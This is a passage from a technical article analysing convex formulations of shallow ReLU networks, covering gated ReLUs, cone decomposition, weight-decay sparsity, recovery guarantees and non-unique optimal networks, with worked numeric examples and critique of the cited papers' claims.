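Each piece is still "responsible" in a weaker sense, because the pieces add up and each makes a definite contribution to each prediction. If we delete only ½(x_1 − x_2)+, the prediction at (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.5, and the other two training predictions stay the same. But a pattern shows only where a piece contributes. To get the network's prediction at a point, we have to add up all the pieces that are on there. Ergen and Pilanci's own formula for their three points works this way, since the term for all three points also enters the predictions for (2,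 2) and (3, 3).

The effective linear model for an input is the sum of the pieces that are on at that input. In this example it is often simpler than the pieces. Suppose x_1 + x_2 is positive. If x_1 is larger than x_2, the first two pieces are on, and (½, ½) + (½, −½) = (1, 0), so the network returns x_1. If x_2 is larger, it returns x_2. So for inputs with a positive sum, the network returns the larger of the two features. That rule is easy to remember, but neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) appears in the list of pieces.

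The first example has more effective linear models than pieces:

| Pieces that are on | Inputs | Effective linear model |
|---|---|---|
| positive only | x_2 > 0 and x_1 ≤ x_2 | (0, 2) |
| both | x_1 > x_2 > 0 | (−1, 3) |
| negative only | x_2 ≤ 0 and x_1 > x_2 | (−1, 1) |
| neither | x_1 ≤ x_2 ≤ 0 | (0, 0) |

All three training points lie on the edges of the region where both pieces are on, which is why (−1, 3) fits them all. The two neighbouring models agree with it along the shared edges, so they also fit the training points there.

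### Neither a partition nor a mixture of experts

One way for a network to consist of linear models for different parts of the data is to divide the input space into regions, each with its own model. In *Gated Linear Networks* (2019), each neuron has this structure. A fixed "context function" assigns each input to a context, and the neuron uses only the weight vector stored for that context.

The effective linear models of a ReLU network also form a partition, as the last table shows. However, the convex program optimizes over the pieces, which add up to the effective models, rather than over each effective model separately. Changing the piece (0, 2) to (0, 3) would alter the effective model in two of the four regions and raise the predictions at (2, 2) and (3, 3) to 6 and 9. Unlike in a true partition, one cannot adjust the model for one region in isolation.

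"Mixture" suggests another design, the mixture of experts, in which several models each make a prediction and a gating function assigns each prediction a weight. The weights depend on the input, lie between zero and one, and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the predictions.

A ReLU network's switches are each 0 or 1, and they need not sum to 1. In the first example, they sum to 2 at (2, 1) and to 0 at (−2, −1). In the second example, this affects the predictions. At (1, 0), the three linear models without their switches give 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. No weighted average of these numbers exceeds 0.5, but the network outputs 1.

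The pieces of a ReLU network are therefore mixed by addition, like the terms in a regression. "Sum of gated linear models" would be a more accurate name than "mixture of linear models", and it would discourage the idea that only one model acts on each input.

### What is convex?

In most places where Ergen and Pilanci use the phrase "convex mixture", "convex" describes the optimisation problem that selects the pieces, not how the selected pieces combine. The convex program's predictions are a plain sum of the pieces, and each piece can be as long as needed to fit the data. A convex combination would instead be a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one.

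The term "convex mixture" applies literally in one place. Each neuron whose weight vector has length at most 1 produces a vector of outputs on the training points. The convex combinations of all these vectors and their negatives form a convex set around the origin. Pilanci and Ergen define the neural gauge as the smallest factor by which this set must be scaled to contain the label vector y. They prove that, as β tends to zero, the gauge equals the smallest total length of pieces that fits the labels.

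For the labels 4, 6 and −1, the factor is 3.41. The two unit neurons involved have the weights (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. With their signs, their outputs are (2, 3, 0) and (0, 0, −0.707), and

(4, 6, −1) = 3.41 × [0.586 × (2, 3, 0) + 0.414 × (0, 0, −0.707)]

The weights 0.586 and 0.414 are the lengths 2 and √2 divided by their sum, so they add up to one. With a positive penalty, the same construction applies to the network's predictions instead of the labels.

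These weights are the pieces' shares of the network's total length. Unlike the weights in a mixture of experts, they are the same for every input, and they are not shares of a prediction. The first piece has a weight of 0.586 but supplies the whole prediction at (2, 2) and none of it at (1, 0). The average inside the brackets is (1.17, 1.76, −0.29), which is far from the labels until we multiply it by the scale factor.

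The gauge also averages the outputs of neurons, which have already passed through their switches, rather than linear models. This makes it useful for geometry, because the labels lie on the surface of the enlarged set and the network uses the neurons at the corners around them. Zeger and Pilanci connect the gauge with "atomic norms" in signal processing, which measure a signal by the smallest total weight needed to build it from a set of basic elements. Here the basic elements are neuron outputs.

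Every shallow network, good or bad, can be written as a convex combination, so that form alone means little. Zeger and Pilanci describe a line of work that treats a network with m neurons as the average of m suitably scaled neurons. The network in the first example is the average of 4(x_2)+ and −2(x_1 − x_2)+. The neural gauge is more informative because it fixes the neurons' length at 1 and finds the smallest possible scale factor.

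### Separating the switch from the coefficients

A ReLU neuron uses one weight vector both to set the coefficients of a linear model and to select the subset of the data on which the model is active. Ideally, the coefficients and the subset could be chosen independently. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) describes the neuron as the product of a linear function and a gate that share this weight vector, and proposes a simpler unit in which each has its own.

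Later papers call this unit a gated ReLU. It has coefficients u and a gate vector g, and outputs x·u if x·g is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Mishkin and colleagues showed that, for a fixed list of gates, training such a network with weight decay is equivalent to the convex program without its inequalities:

minimise ½‖D_1 X u_1 + … + D_P X u_P − y‖² + β(‖u_1‖ + … + ‖u_P‖)

This is an ordinary group lasso. It needs only one vector per pattern because the positive and negative pieces can merge once they no longer have to stay inside a cone, as Mishkin and Pilanci (2023) point out in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*.

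On the three points with labels 4, 6 and −1, the gated optimum uses the linear model (1, 1) for the first two points, (2, 2) and (3, 3), and the model (−1, 0) for the third, (1, 0). The norms of these models sum to √2 + 1, or about 2.41, compared with 3.41 for the ReLU network. The ReLU network cannot use the same models because a neuron with weights (1, 1) would also be on at the third point, and a neuron with weights (1, 0) and a negative output weight would also be on at the first two.

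The gated network fits the authors' language much better than the ReLU network does. The linear model x_1 + x_2 alone predicts the first two points, and −x_1 alone predicts the third. But the gated network's predictions on new inputs can depend on the choice of gates, because the coefficients no longer determine the gates and many gate vectors produce the same pattern on the training data. At the new input (3, 2), the network outputs 5 with the gates (−1, 2) and (1, −2), but −3 with the gates (−1, 1.1) and (1, −1.1). Both versions have the same coefficients, training predictions and penalty in the convex program. The ReLU network, whose weights fix its gates, outputs 3 at this input.

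The output of a gated network can also jump. With the first pair of gates, it is close to 3 on one side of (2, 1) and close to −2 on the other. A ReLU piece switches off exactly where its linear model reaches zero, which keeps the function continuous, but tying the switch to the coefficients makes the subsets harder to interpret.

Any ReLU network whose weights are fixed is also a gated network, with each neuron's own weights as its gate. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks* (2022) uses this to build a "frozen-gate" version of a ReLU network. The two networks are identical when the gates freeze, but further training changes only the linear weights of the frozen version, and it diverges from the ordinary network. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) compares ReLU networks with two gated networks whose gates are constant from the beginning, one with gates suited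 to a linear solution and the other with gates suited to a non-linear solution. On a task that gradually becomes impossible for a linear classifier, the ReLU networks learned at the same speed as the faster of the two gated networks. Gated networks can thus model ReLU networks well when somebody has chosen the right gates, but a ReLU network's gates have to be learned during training.

### From gated networks back to ReLU networks

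Mishkin and colleagues studied when a solution of the easier gated problem can be turned into a ReLU network. Their method, cone decomposition, writes each gated vector u_i as a difference v_i − w_i of two vectors inside the activation cone for the same pattern. The training outputs do not change, because ReLUs with weights v_i and w_i are both active at exactly the training points the pattern selects.

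Such a decomposition exists whenever the cone has an interior. If c is a vector strictly inside the cone, then u_i + tc is also inside it for a large enough number t. Since tc is inside the cone too, u_i = (u_i + tc) − tc is a valid decomposition. The program can again omit the cones that have no interior.

With no penalty (β = 0), the extra length does not increase the objective. Mishkin and colleagues therefore prove that, for a suitable selection of patterns, the gated program and the ReLU program reach the same minimum as the full ReLU program. This equivalence in training loss is exact, but it does not guarantee that the two networks agree on new inputs.

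The three-point example shows the difference. The shortest decompositions of the two gated vectors are

(1, 1) = (0, 2) − (−1, 1)

(−1, 0) = (0, −1) − (1, −1)

This gives four ReLU neurons with a total length of 5.83. They reproduce the training labels exactly, but at (3, 2) they output 3, while the gated network they came from outputs 5 or −3, depending on its gates. Two of the four neurons, (−1, 1) and (0, −1), output zero at every training point. Deleting them leaves (0, 2) and (1, −1), which form the optimal ReLU network. Deleting such neurons doesn't give the optimal network in general, but the example shows that a decomposition can contain neurons that have no effect on the training data and still affect predictions elsewhere.

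With a positive penalty, the added length matters and the equivalence is only approximate. Let d* be the optimal value of the gated program and p* that of the full ReLU program. For a suitable selection of patterns, Mishkin and colleagues prove that

d* ≤ p* ≤ d* + 2βκ(‖u_1‖ + … + ‖u_P‖)

where the u_i are the gated solution. The number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of a matrix made from some of the training inputs, with signs set by a pattern. It is always at least 1, and it is large when the inputs are nearly redundant and the cones are narrow. A narrow cone makes decomposition expensive because its members all point in nearly the same direction, so it takes two long vectors to produce a short difference across the cone. Mishkin and colleagues show that no single constant can bound this expense for all datasets.

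For a very small β, the gated optimum in the example is about 2.41β and the ReLU optimum about 3.41β. Even with κ = 1, the theorem would only guarantee that the ReLU value is at most 7.24β. The bound is correct but loose here, and it approaches zero as β does.

For linearly independent training inputs, Mishkin and colleagues also state a stronger result, an explicit formula that splits any vector into two vectors whose combined length is at most twice the original length. The formula fails on the points (2, 2) and (1, 0). For the pattern "on at the first, off at the second", it splits (1, 1) into (0, 1) − (−1, 0). A ReLU neuron with weights (−1, 0) is off at (2, 2), so the resulting network outputs 2 there instead of 4. The shortest valid split has a combined length of 3.41, which is more than twice the length of (1, 1), 1.41. This error does not affect the general bound above, which relies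 on a separate result that allows for narrow cones.

In practice, gated and ReLU networks often predict about equally well. Mishkin and colleagues compared the two on 18 small classification datasets, training both through their convex programs. The test accuracies were within two percentage points on 13 datasets. The largest gap was on spectf, a heart-imaging dataset, where the gated network reached 87.5% and the ReLU network 75.0%. They tuned the settings for each method separately, so the gates may not explain the whole gap. Networks with similar accuracy can also contain different linear models. In the three-point example, both networks fit the data perfectly, one with 2x_2 and −(x_1 − x_2), the other with x_1 + x_2 and −x_1.

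## What decides how many linear models remain?

The convex program for the points (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0) allows up to six linear pieces, but the optimal network found above has only two. The penalty on the lengths of the pieces keeps the other four at zero. How many pieces it removes depends on its strength β, the labels and where the inputs lie.

### Why weight decay can remove a neuron

Unlike the lasso penalty, a squared penalty in ordinary regression shrinks weights without setting them to zero. A small weight t reduces the error by an amount proportional to t but adds a penalty proportional to t², so some nonzero weight always gives a lower total of error and penalty than a zero weight.

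A neuron behaves differently because its two weights multiply each other. Suppose there is one training example, with x = 1 and label 0.5, and β = 0.8. If u = α = t, the neuron outputs t². This reduces the error by slightly less than 0.5t², but weight decay adds a penalty of 0.8t². The penalty is larger than the reduction for every nonzero t, so the best neuron has both weights at zero. With a label of 1, the reduction would be close to t² for small t, which is more than the penalty, and the best neuron would output 0.2.

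In the convex program, the same threshold comes from the shape of the penalty β‖v‖. Growing a piece from zero to length t adds βt to the penalty, whatever the direction, whereas a penalty on the squared length would add much less when t is small. The length has a corner at zero but is smooth everywhere else, so changing (3, 0) to (3, 0.1) adds less than 0.002 to it. The penalty can therefore set a whole vector to zero, but it does very little to shrink a single small coefficient in a vector that stays nonzero.

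### A test for optimality

The constraint in Pilanci and Ergen's dual problem also provides a test of whether a given network is optimal. Let ρ be the residual vector, which contains the label minus the network's prediction for each training point. No new neuron may reduce the error by more than the penalty it adds, so an optimal network must satisfy

|ρ·(Xu)+| ≤ β for every u of length 1

Any piece in the network must reach the limit exactly, at +β for a positive piece and −β for a negative one. Otherwise we could lower the total by making the piece longer or shorter. Since the program is convex, a network that meets both conditions is optimal.

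A pattern that reaches the limit β may have a piece but does not need one, so Mishkin and Pilanci distinguish the patterns that reach the limit from those that some optimal solution uses. They also show that the optimality conditions fix the direction of each possible piece, so only its length remains to be determined.

For a gated network, the test is a short calculation for each pattern. We add up the training inputs for which the gate is on, each multiplied by its residual, and check that the resulting vector has length at most β. For a ReLU network, we have to search over all directions u. Ergen and Pilanci (2020) point out in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that this search is NP-hard in general.

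### The three-point example with a positive penalty

The labels are again 4, 6 and −1. Take a positive piece (0, a) and a negative piece (b, −b). The positive piece predicts 2a and 3a at the first two points and the negative piece predicts −b at the third, so the total splits into two separate problems:

½ · 13(a − 2)² + βa and ½(b − 1)² + √2βb

Their solutions are a = 2 − β/13 and b = 1 − √2β, which gives

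f(x) = (2 − β/13)(x_2)+ − (1 − √2β)(x_1 − x_2)+

To check that no other network does better, we need the residual, which is (2β/13, 3β/13, −√2β). For a direction u = (u_1, u_2) of length 1,

ρ·(Xu)+ = β[(u_1 + u_2)+ − √2(u_1)+]

The expression in square brackets lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 only at (0, 1) and −1 only at (1, −1)/√2. These are the directions of the two pieces, so the network passes the test.

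At β = 1/√2 (about 0.71), the coefficient of the negative piece reaches zero and the piece disappears. From there to β = 1, the residual at the third point is −1, and the tested quantity is β(u_1 + u_2)+ − (u_1)+. This quantity ranges from −0.71 to β and reaches the limit only at (0, 1), so only the positive piece remains.

Beyond β = 1, the direction (0, 1) fails the test, and the piece starts to tilt towards (1, 1). A piece in that direction produces larger outputs at (2, 2) and (3, 3) for the same length, which matters more as the penalty on length grows. The last piece disappears at β = √1301 (about 36.1), the largest value of |y·(Xu)+| over all directions.

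| β | Positive piece | Negative piece | Predictions (labels 4, 6, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0, 1.99) | (0.86, −0.86) | 3.98, 5.98, −0.86 |
| 0.5 | (0, 1.96) | (0.29, −0.29) | 3.92, 5.88, −0.29 |
| 0.8 | (0, 1.94) | none | 3.88, 5.82, 0 |
| 10 | (0.62, 0.78) | none | 2.79, 4.19, 0.62 |
| 37 | none | none | 0, 0, 0 |

As β increases, the negative piece disappears first because it fits only one point, which has a small label. At β = 0.8 the network is simpler to describe than at β = 0.1, but it no longer fits the third point. At β = 10 its prediction there has the wrong sign. The choice of β therefore partly determines how many linear models remain, and a short list may simply reflect a heavy penalty.

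### The shortest solution can have more pieces

The penalty charges for total length and takes no account of the number of pieces. The two can conflict, as the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all with label 1, show. Two neurons fit them exactly:

f(x) = (x_1)+ + (x_2 − x_1)+

Two linear pieces would fit the data, but their total length is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The optimal network given earlier has three pieces with a total length of about 2.12. Only the directions of those three pieces reach the limit in the optimality test, so no other network does as well, and weight decay selects three pieces instead of two.

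Ergen and Pilanci give a condition under which the shortest exact fit also has the fewest neurons. It resembles conditions from compressed sensing, the study of reconstructing a sparse signal from few measurements. They prove that the condition holds for whitened data with at least as many features as training points.

For other data, the general bound of n + 1 pieces mentioned earlier applies. Mishkin and Pilanci lower it slightly by showing that if no piece can be dropped from an optimal solution, the pieces' output vectors on the training data are linearly independent. At most n vectors in n dimensions can be independent, so n pieces are always enough. The example above needs all three of its pieces.

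This bound is weak for large n. Ergen and Pilanci (2023) use a heart-signal dataset with 2,393 training points and three features. The bound allows 2,393 pieces, with 7,179 coefficients in total, to fit 2,393 labels. Their CIFAR-10 experiment trains a network with 4,096 neurons on 50,000 small colour photographs. Any network of that width satisfies the bound, whether or not it is sparse. The bound also does not depend on β or the labels, although both affect the number of pieces, as the three-point example showed.

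Measurements of how many linear models remain would be more informative. Ergen and Pilanci describe the optimal solutions as "typically extremely sparse" in practical applications. This is plausible, but the experiments just mentioned don't support it, because they compare training objectives and prediction performance, which don't show how many linear models remain.

### Spike-free data

On spike-free data, the optimal network needs at most two linear models, one positive and one negative, however many training points there are. For whitened data with n ≤ d, Ergen and Pilanci give an exact formula for both.

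Suppose there are four inputs, each of length 1 along its own axis, with labels 3, 4, −2 and 0. The positive labels form the vector (3, 4, 0, 0), which has length 5. The negative label, with its sign flipped, forms (0, 0, 2, 0), which has length 2. The optimal pieces are these two vectors, each with its length reduced by β. With β = 1 they are (2.4, 3.2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The negative piece disappears at β = 2 and the positive one at β = 5.

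The same calculation works for any whitened inputs with n ≤ d. The positive piece is the sum of the positively labelled inputs, each multiplied by its label, with the length of the sum reduced by β. Each piece can therefore be read as a kind of template made from the examples whose labels share a sign.

For classification with labels of 1 and −1 and the hinge loss, each piece remains only while β is below the square root of the number of examples in its class, so the smaller class loses its linear model first as β increases. With 100 positive and 25 negative examples, the thresholds are 10 and 5. At β = 7, only the positive piece remains, and the network outputs zero for all 25 negative training examples.

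The guarantee for whitened data applies where a nonlinear network is least necessary. If n inputs are linearly independent, one linear model can fit any labels. With more points than features, whitening can make the features uncorrelated, but it cannot put all the inputs at right angles to one another. For example, the two one-feature inputs 0.71 and −0.71 form a whitened feature, since their squares add to about 1. A neuron with weight 1 outputs 0.71 and 0 on them, which no linear model without a constant term can do, so these data are not spike-free.

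Ergen and Pilanci believe that spike-free data are "far more generic and common" than their examples suggest. They prove that random Gaussian data become spike-free as the number of features grows without limit. CIFAR-10 is far from this case, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 features.

### Few pieces can still use many features

Even two pieces may be hard to read if each has thousands of coefficients. The length penalty removes whole pieces, but it usually leaves the remaining ones dense. For whitened photographs, each piece would be a weighted sum of training images, and almost every pixel would have a nonzero coefficient. The piece (0, 2) in the three-point example has a zero coefficient because of the third point's position, and that coefficient becomes nonzero once β exceeds 1.

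A different penalty can make the coefficients sparse as well. In the 2023 paper, Ergen and Pilanci replace the squared length of each neuron's input weights with the square of the sum of their absolute values. After the same rescaling, the penalty in the convex program becomes β times the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients, so the problem is a lasso with the usual cone constraints.

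With β = 1 and no cone constraints, the length penalty shrinks a single piece pulled towards (3, 0.5) to about (2.01, 0.34), while the absolute-value penalty shrinks it to (2, 0), which uses only one feature.

The new penalty does not guarantee the simplest pieces. As β tends to zero in the three-point example, the network 3(x_2)+ − (x_1)+ fits all the labels with one feature per piece, and its absolute coefficients sum to 4. The original network, 2(x_2)+ − (x_1 − x_2)+, has the same sum, so the penalty does not distinguish between them, even though the network with one feature per piece is easier to read.

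Limiting each neuron to a few features also reduces the number of possible patterns. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, first choose a neuron's features and then count the patterns possible with those features alone. For 100 points and 10 features, if each neuron may use only two features, there are 45 pairs of features with at most 200 patterns each. The total is at most 9,000 patterns, compared with up to 3.8 trillion if each neuron may use all 10 features.

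### Recovering a linear model

A sparse description is more valuable if it matches the process that produced the labels. Wang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks Learn the Simplest Model*, studied when this happens. They generated labels from a known simple model, which they call "planted", and asked whether the optimal network would recover it regardless of how many neurons were available.

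Wang and colleagues' sharpest result concerns labels generated by a planted linear model. Their network has ReLU neurons and a skip connection, an additional linear term that is always on, and it must fit the labels exactly with the smallest possible weight-decay penalty. They proved that for random Gaussian inputs, if n > 2d, then with high probability the optimal network consists of the planted linear model, with every ReLU neuron at zero. If n < 2d, then with high probability the network fails to recover the planted model. Ordinary linear regression needs only about d points, so between d and 2d points the network's extra flexibility is a disadvantage.

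The pattern count helps explain the factor of two. A ReLU neuron that is on at every training point behaves as a linear model on those points. For Gaussian inputs, all 2^n on/off patterns are equally likely to occur, so the chance that such a neuron exists is P/2^n, which is exactly one half at n = 2d. With 10 features, the chance is about 91% for 15 points, 50% for 20 and 3% for 30.

If the planted model is positive at every training point, a ReLU neuron with the same weights fits equally well and has the same penalty. The two differ on new inputs where the linear model is negative, because the neuron outputs zero there. Wang and colleagues' failure result for the range between d and 2d applies to planted models of this kind.

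The recovery result relies on the "neural isometry condition", a strict version of the optimality test. The planted model reaches the limit, and every other pattern must stay below it. This rules out any other optimal network, apart from trivial changes such as splitting a neuron in two. The threshold of 2d applies to one fixed planted model. Recovering every possible linear model from the same inputs takes more data. For one family of random matrices, about 7.6 points per feature are enough.

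Their results for nonlinear models are weaker. For a plain ReLU network and a single planted ReLU neuron, they prove recovery only in the limit of infinitely many Gaussian inputs. When the labels are noisy, only one linear model still remains at the optimum for some range of β if the network has a skip connection and a normalisation layer and there is enough data. The distance between that model's weights and the true ones is at most of the order of β plus the size of the noise.

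### Recovering a sparse network

Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci consider a planted shallow network in which most hidden weights are zero. They use a gated version with a fixed list of gates, so the outputs are linear in the unknown weights. They replace weight decay with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. Their algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, takes a gradient step, keeps a set number of the largest weights, sets the rest to zero and repeats.

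The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a single output. Every pattern on the list must be on for at least a fixed fraction of the training points, and any two must differ on at least a fixed fraction. The algorithm then recovers the planted weights to any desired accuracy with high probability.

The assumption about differing patterns is hard to satisfy. A complete list for real-valued weights on two or more features includes neighbouring cones, and crossing from one to the next usually changes the neuron's response to only one training point. The assumption is more natural in one of the cases they discuss, where every hidden weight is −1, 0 or 1, so there are only finitely many possible neurons.

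The constants are also large. During the search, the algorithm must keep at least 32 times as many weights as the planted network contains. The theorem also relies on a lemma about sets of weights at least 65 times as large as the planted one, and the lemma's lower bound is positive only if the number of weights in such a set is below the fourth root of n, the number of training points. With ten planted weights, the set would contain at least 650 weights, so n would have to exceed 178 billion.

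In practice the method needs far less data. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci tested it on planted networks with 50,000 random inputs and 100 features. They sampled the gates randomly and updated them during training, so the theorem does not cover these experiments. They compared the method with iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a dense network and gradually removes its smallest weights. In one test with ten outputs, ten neurons and at most ten nonzero weights, the method's typical error was about 0.4% of the largest output, compared with about 6% for pruning.

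On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a sparse network with one neuron and one nonzero input weight distinguished zeros from ones with 98.85% test accuracy, so a single linear piece that uses one pixel is nearly enough for this easy task. Pruning to the same size gave 50%, no better than chance. For all ten digits, a network with ten neurons and at most 1,000 nonzero weights reached 88.73%, compared with 77.66% for pruning.

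## Is there only one such description?

In the three-point examples, only one optimal network passed the optimality test. With four points there can be several. Take (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all with label 1. As β tends to zero, both of these networks are optimal:

f(x) = (x_1 + x_2)+ + (−x_1 − x_2)+ = |x_1 + x_2|

g(x) = (x_1 − x_2)+ + (x_2 − x_1)+ = |x_1 − x_2|

Each fits all four labels with two positive pieces of length √2, so each has a total length of 2√2, or about 2.83.

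As in the three-point example, a dual vector shows that no exact fit has a smaller total length. Here its four entries are all 1/√2. Its inner product with the four outputs of a neuron whose weights (a, b) have length 1 is (|a| + |b|)/√2, which is never more than 1. Its inner product with the labels is 4/√2 = 2√2, so the total length of any exact fit must be at least 2√2.

Any weighted average of f and g also fits the labels at the same cost, but these networks disagree away from the training points:

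| Input | f | g | Equal average of f and g |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four training points | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

At (1, 1), an optimal network can output any number from 0 to 2. The equal average has four pieces and returns the larger of |x_1| and |x_2|.

The networks also pair the data differently. In f, one linear piece covers (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other covers the remaining two points. In g, (1, 0) is paired with (0, −1) instead. The data don't favor either pairing, because flipping the sign of the second coordinate leaves the dataset unchanged and turns f into g. So the data give no reason to conclude from f that (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong together.

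This ambiguity is more serious than the one about pieces on the border between cones, where two readings described the same network. Here every piece lies strictly inside its cone, and the networks are different functions. They also remain tied when the penalty β is positive. For any such β below √2, the optimal networks are the same ones multiplied by 1 − β/√2, so at β = 0.1 they all predict about 0.93 at every training point.

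### What all optimal networks share

Mishkin and Pilanci described the set of optimal solutions in general. All optimal solutions make the same predictions on the training data. If two made different predictions, we could average their pieces, which the convex program allows because the average of two vectors in a cone stays in the cone. The squared error of the averaged solution would be strictly below the average of the two errors, and its penalty would be no higher than the average of the two penalties, so the original solutions could not both have been optimal. Since optimal solutions have equal errors, their total lengths must be equal too.

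Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) point out in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* that averaging also fixes the directions of the pieces. This follows from the triangle inequality, as it did for merging neurons. So each pattern has one possible direction for its positive piece and one for its negative piece, and only their sizes can vary.

In the four-point example, the possible pieces are multiples of (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). If their sizes are a, b, c and d, fitting the four labels requires

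a + d = 1, a + b = 1, b + c = 1, c + d = 1

Therefore c = a and b = d = 1 − a, where a can be any number from 0 to 1. The optimal solutions form a line segment with f at one end and g at the other. The sizes only have to be non-negative and satisfy some linear equations, so with more degrees of freedom the solutions form a polygon or, in higher dimensions, a polyhedron.

Mishkin and Pilanci also give an exact test for uniqueness. Collect every piece that appears in at least one optimal solution, and write down its outputs on the training points. The convex program has a single solution exactly when these output vectors are linearly independent. In the example they are not, because

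(1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1)

The pieces on the left can therefore grow while those on the right shrink, without any change in the predictions.

The test can also fail when the network is unique, because a piece on the border between two cones can give the program many solutions that all describe the same network. A unique solution of the program still guarantees a unique network, apart from reordering and splitting neurons.

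This weakens the case for calling the convex model transparent in Lipton's algorithmic sense. Convexity guarantees the same minimum value and the same training predictions, but two solvers can return networks with different outputs at (1, 1).

### Different pieces, same function

Even when the optimal function is unique, its pieces may not be. Take the six corners of a regular hexagon, each at distance 1 from the origin, with one corner at (1, 0), and label them all 1. As β tends to zero, one optimal network has three positive pieces that point at alternate corners:

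(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2)

Another has three pieces that point at the other corners, the negatives of these vectors. Both fit the labels with a total length of 3, and a dual vector with all entries equal to ½ shows that 3 is the minimum.

These networks have no piece in common, yet they give the same output for every input. For any number t, (t)+ − (−t)+ = t, so the difference between the networks is the sum of three linear functions. Those functions' weight vectors add up to zero, so the difference is zero everywhere.

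At the input (1, 0), one network gets its whole output from a single piece, while the other gets half from each of two pieces. No test of inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart. The effective linear model is (1, 0) for both. It depends only on the function, so it is a safer basis for explaining a prediction than the separate pieces are.

A trained network has definite weights, so anyone who can inspect them can list its pieces. That list is correct, but in cases like this one it includes details that neither the data nor the network's behaviour determines.

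### Minimal solutions and pruning

One way to choose among optimal networks is to prefer those with few pieces. Mishkin and Pilanci call an optimal solution minimal if no other optimal solution uses only some of its pieces. An optimal solution is minimal if and only if the output vectors of its pieces are linearly independent, so the minimal solutions are exactly the corners of the polyhedron. In the four-point example, f and g are minimal, but the mixtures between them are not.

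The pruning algorithm starts from any optimal solution and moves to a corner. It finds a combination of the pieces' output vectors that adds up to zero, then enlarges some pieces and shrinks others in those proportions until one disappears. It repeats this until the remaining output vectors are linearly independent. The training predictions don't change, so every network along the way is still optimal.

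Starting from the equal average of f and g, the algorithm can shrink either pair of pieces, ending at f or g depending on an arbitrary choice of sign. The prediction at (1, 1) changes from 1 to either 2 or 0. The pruned network is just as good by the training criterion and easier to read, but it is a different network, so its pieces do not explain the original network's predictions.

Mishkin and Pilanci describe minimal networks as the optimal networks of smallest width. That holds under an extra condition on the data, which they call group dependence, but not in general. Kim and colleagues study a counterexample with one feature, a penalised bias, and two training points, −√3 and √3, both labelled 1. As β tends to zero, a single neuron that outputs the constant 1 is optimal, with length 1. Another optimal network is

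¼(1 + √3x)+ + ¼(1 − √3x)+

It has two pieces of length ½ and outputs ½ at x = 0. Both networks are minimal, so the algorithm would leave the two-piece network as it is and never find the simpler one.

Another way to settle a tie is to choose the solution with the smallest sum of squared piece lengths, which Mishkin and Pilanci also study. This solution is always unique. On the four points, it is the equal average of f and g, which preserves the symmetry of the data but has the longest list, with all four pieces.

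Minimal networks can still be large, so an approximate version of the algorithm keeps removing neurons and adjusts the others by least squares to preserve the training predictions. Mishkin and Pilanci compared it with removing the neurons with the smallest weights, those with the smallest weighted gradients, or randomly chosen ones. They used ten small classification datasets, starting from networks with at most 50 neurons, and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, starting from at most 100.

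Mishkin and Pilanci's method generally kept its test accuracy for longer than the others as neurons were removed. On the dataset hill-valley, the gap between it and removal by weight size reached about 40 percentage points. The comparison favours their method, though, because it readjusts the surviving neurons after each removal and the alternatives don't. Removal by weight or gradient preserved training accuracy nearly as well until most neurons were gone. Mishkin and Pilanci suggest that the networks contain many very small neurons that hardly affect the predictions. If so, the full list of pieces would overstate how many matter.

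### How much can equally good networks disagree?

Mishkin and Pilanci also searched the optimal set directly for networks that did well or badly on new data. They first trained networks with up to 1,000 neurons on small classification datasets, using 500 sampled activation patterns. All the networks compared on a dataset had the same training predictions and the same penalty.

| Dataset | Lowest median test accuracy | Highest median test accuracy |
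|---|---|---|
| horse-colic | 59% | 85% |
| parkinsons | 65% | 88% |
| mammographic | 57% | 78% |
| planning | 52% | 70% |
| fertility | 64% | 69% |

The gap was at least ten percentage points on eight of the ten datasets in their main table, although they report nine in the text. They concluded that the training objective is "badly under-determined even for shallow neural networks".

The highest accuracies usually came from networks chosen using the test labels, so the table shows how much freedom the training problem leaves, and nobody could expect to reach those figures in practice. Choosing with a separate validation set gave a lower median accuracy than the solution with the smallest sum of squares on eight of the ten datasets, and the same accuracy on the other two. On the mammographic dataset, accuracy fell from 77% to 57%.

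For explanation, the disagreement between optimal networks matters more than their accuracy. Two optimal networks for the parkinsons dataset fit the same patients equally well, but their linear pieces could give a doctor quite different explanations.

### Are ties rare?

The four-point example is very symmetrical, and such ties may be rare in real data. Kim and colleagues conjecture that the set of datasets with more than one optimal exact fit has measure zero, but they leave the proof to future work. If they are right, a dataset drawn at random from a continuous distribution would have a tie with probability zero.

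For one feature and a penalised bias, they also constructed infinitely many datasets of each size, from two points upwards, in which infinitely many exact fits tie as optimal. In one example with five points, gradient descent on a network with ten neurons found various optimal fits. Boursier and Flammarion had proved that the optimal function is unique for one feature if the network also has an unpenalised linear term. Kim and colleagues found that this guarantee fails without the linear term, without the bias, or with two features.

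Mishkin and Pilanci prove that the program with sampled patterns almost surely has a unique solution if the inputs come from a continuous distribution and some further conditions hold. One of these is that every pattern is on for at least as many training points as the number of patterns times the number of features. With 500 patterns and 10 features, each pattern must be on for at least 5,000 points. Their experiments on small datasets are far from meeting this condition. Some of those datasets also have features with only a few possible values, which makes exact ties more likely. A numerical solver may also treat a near-tie as a tie.

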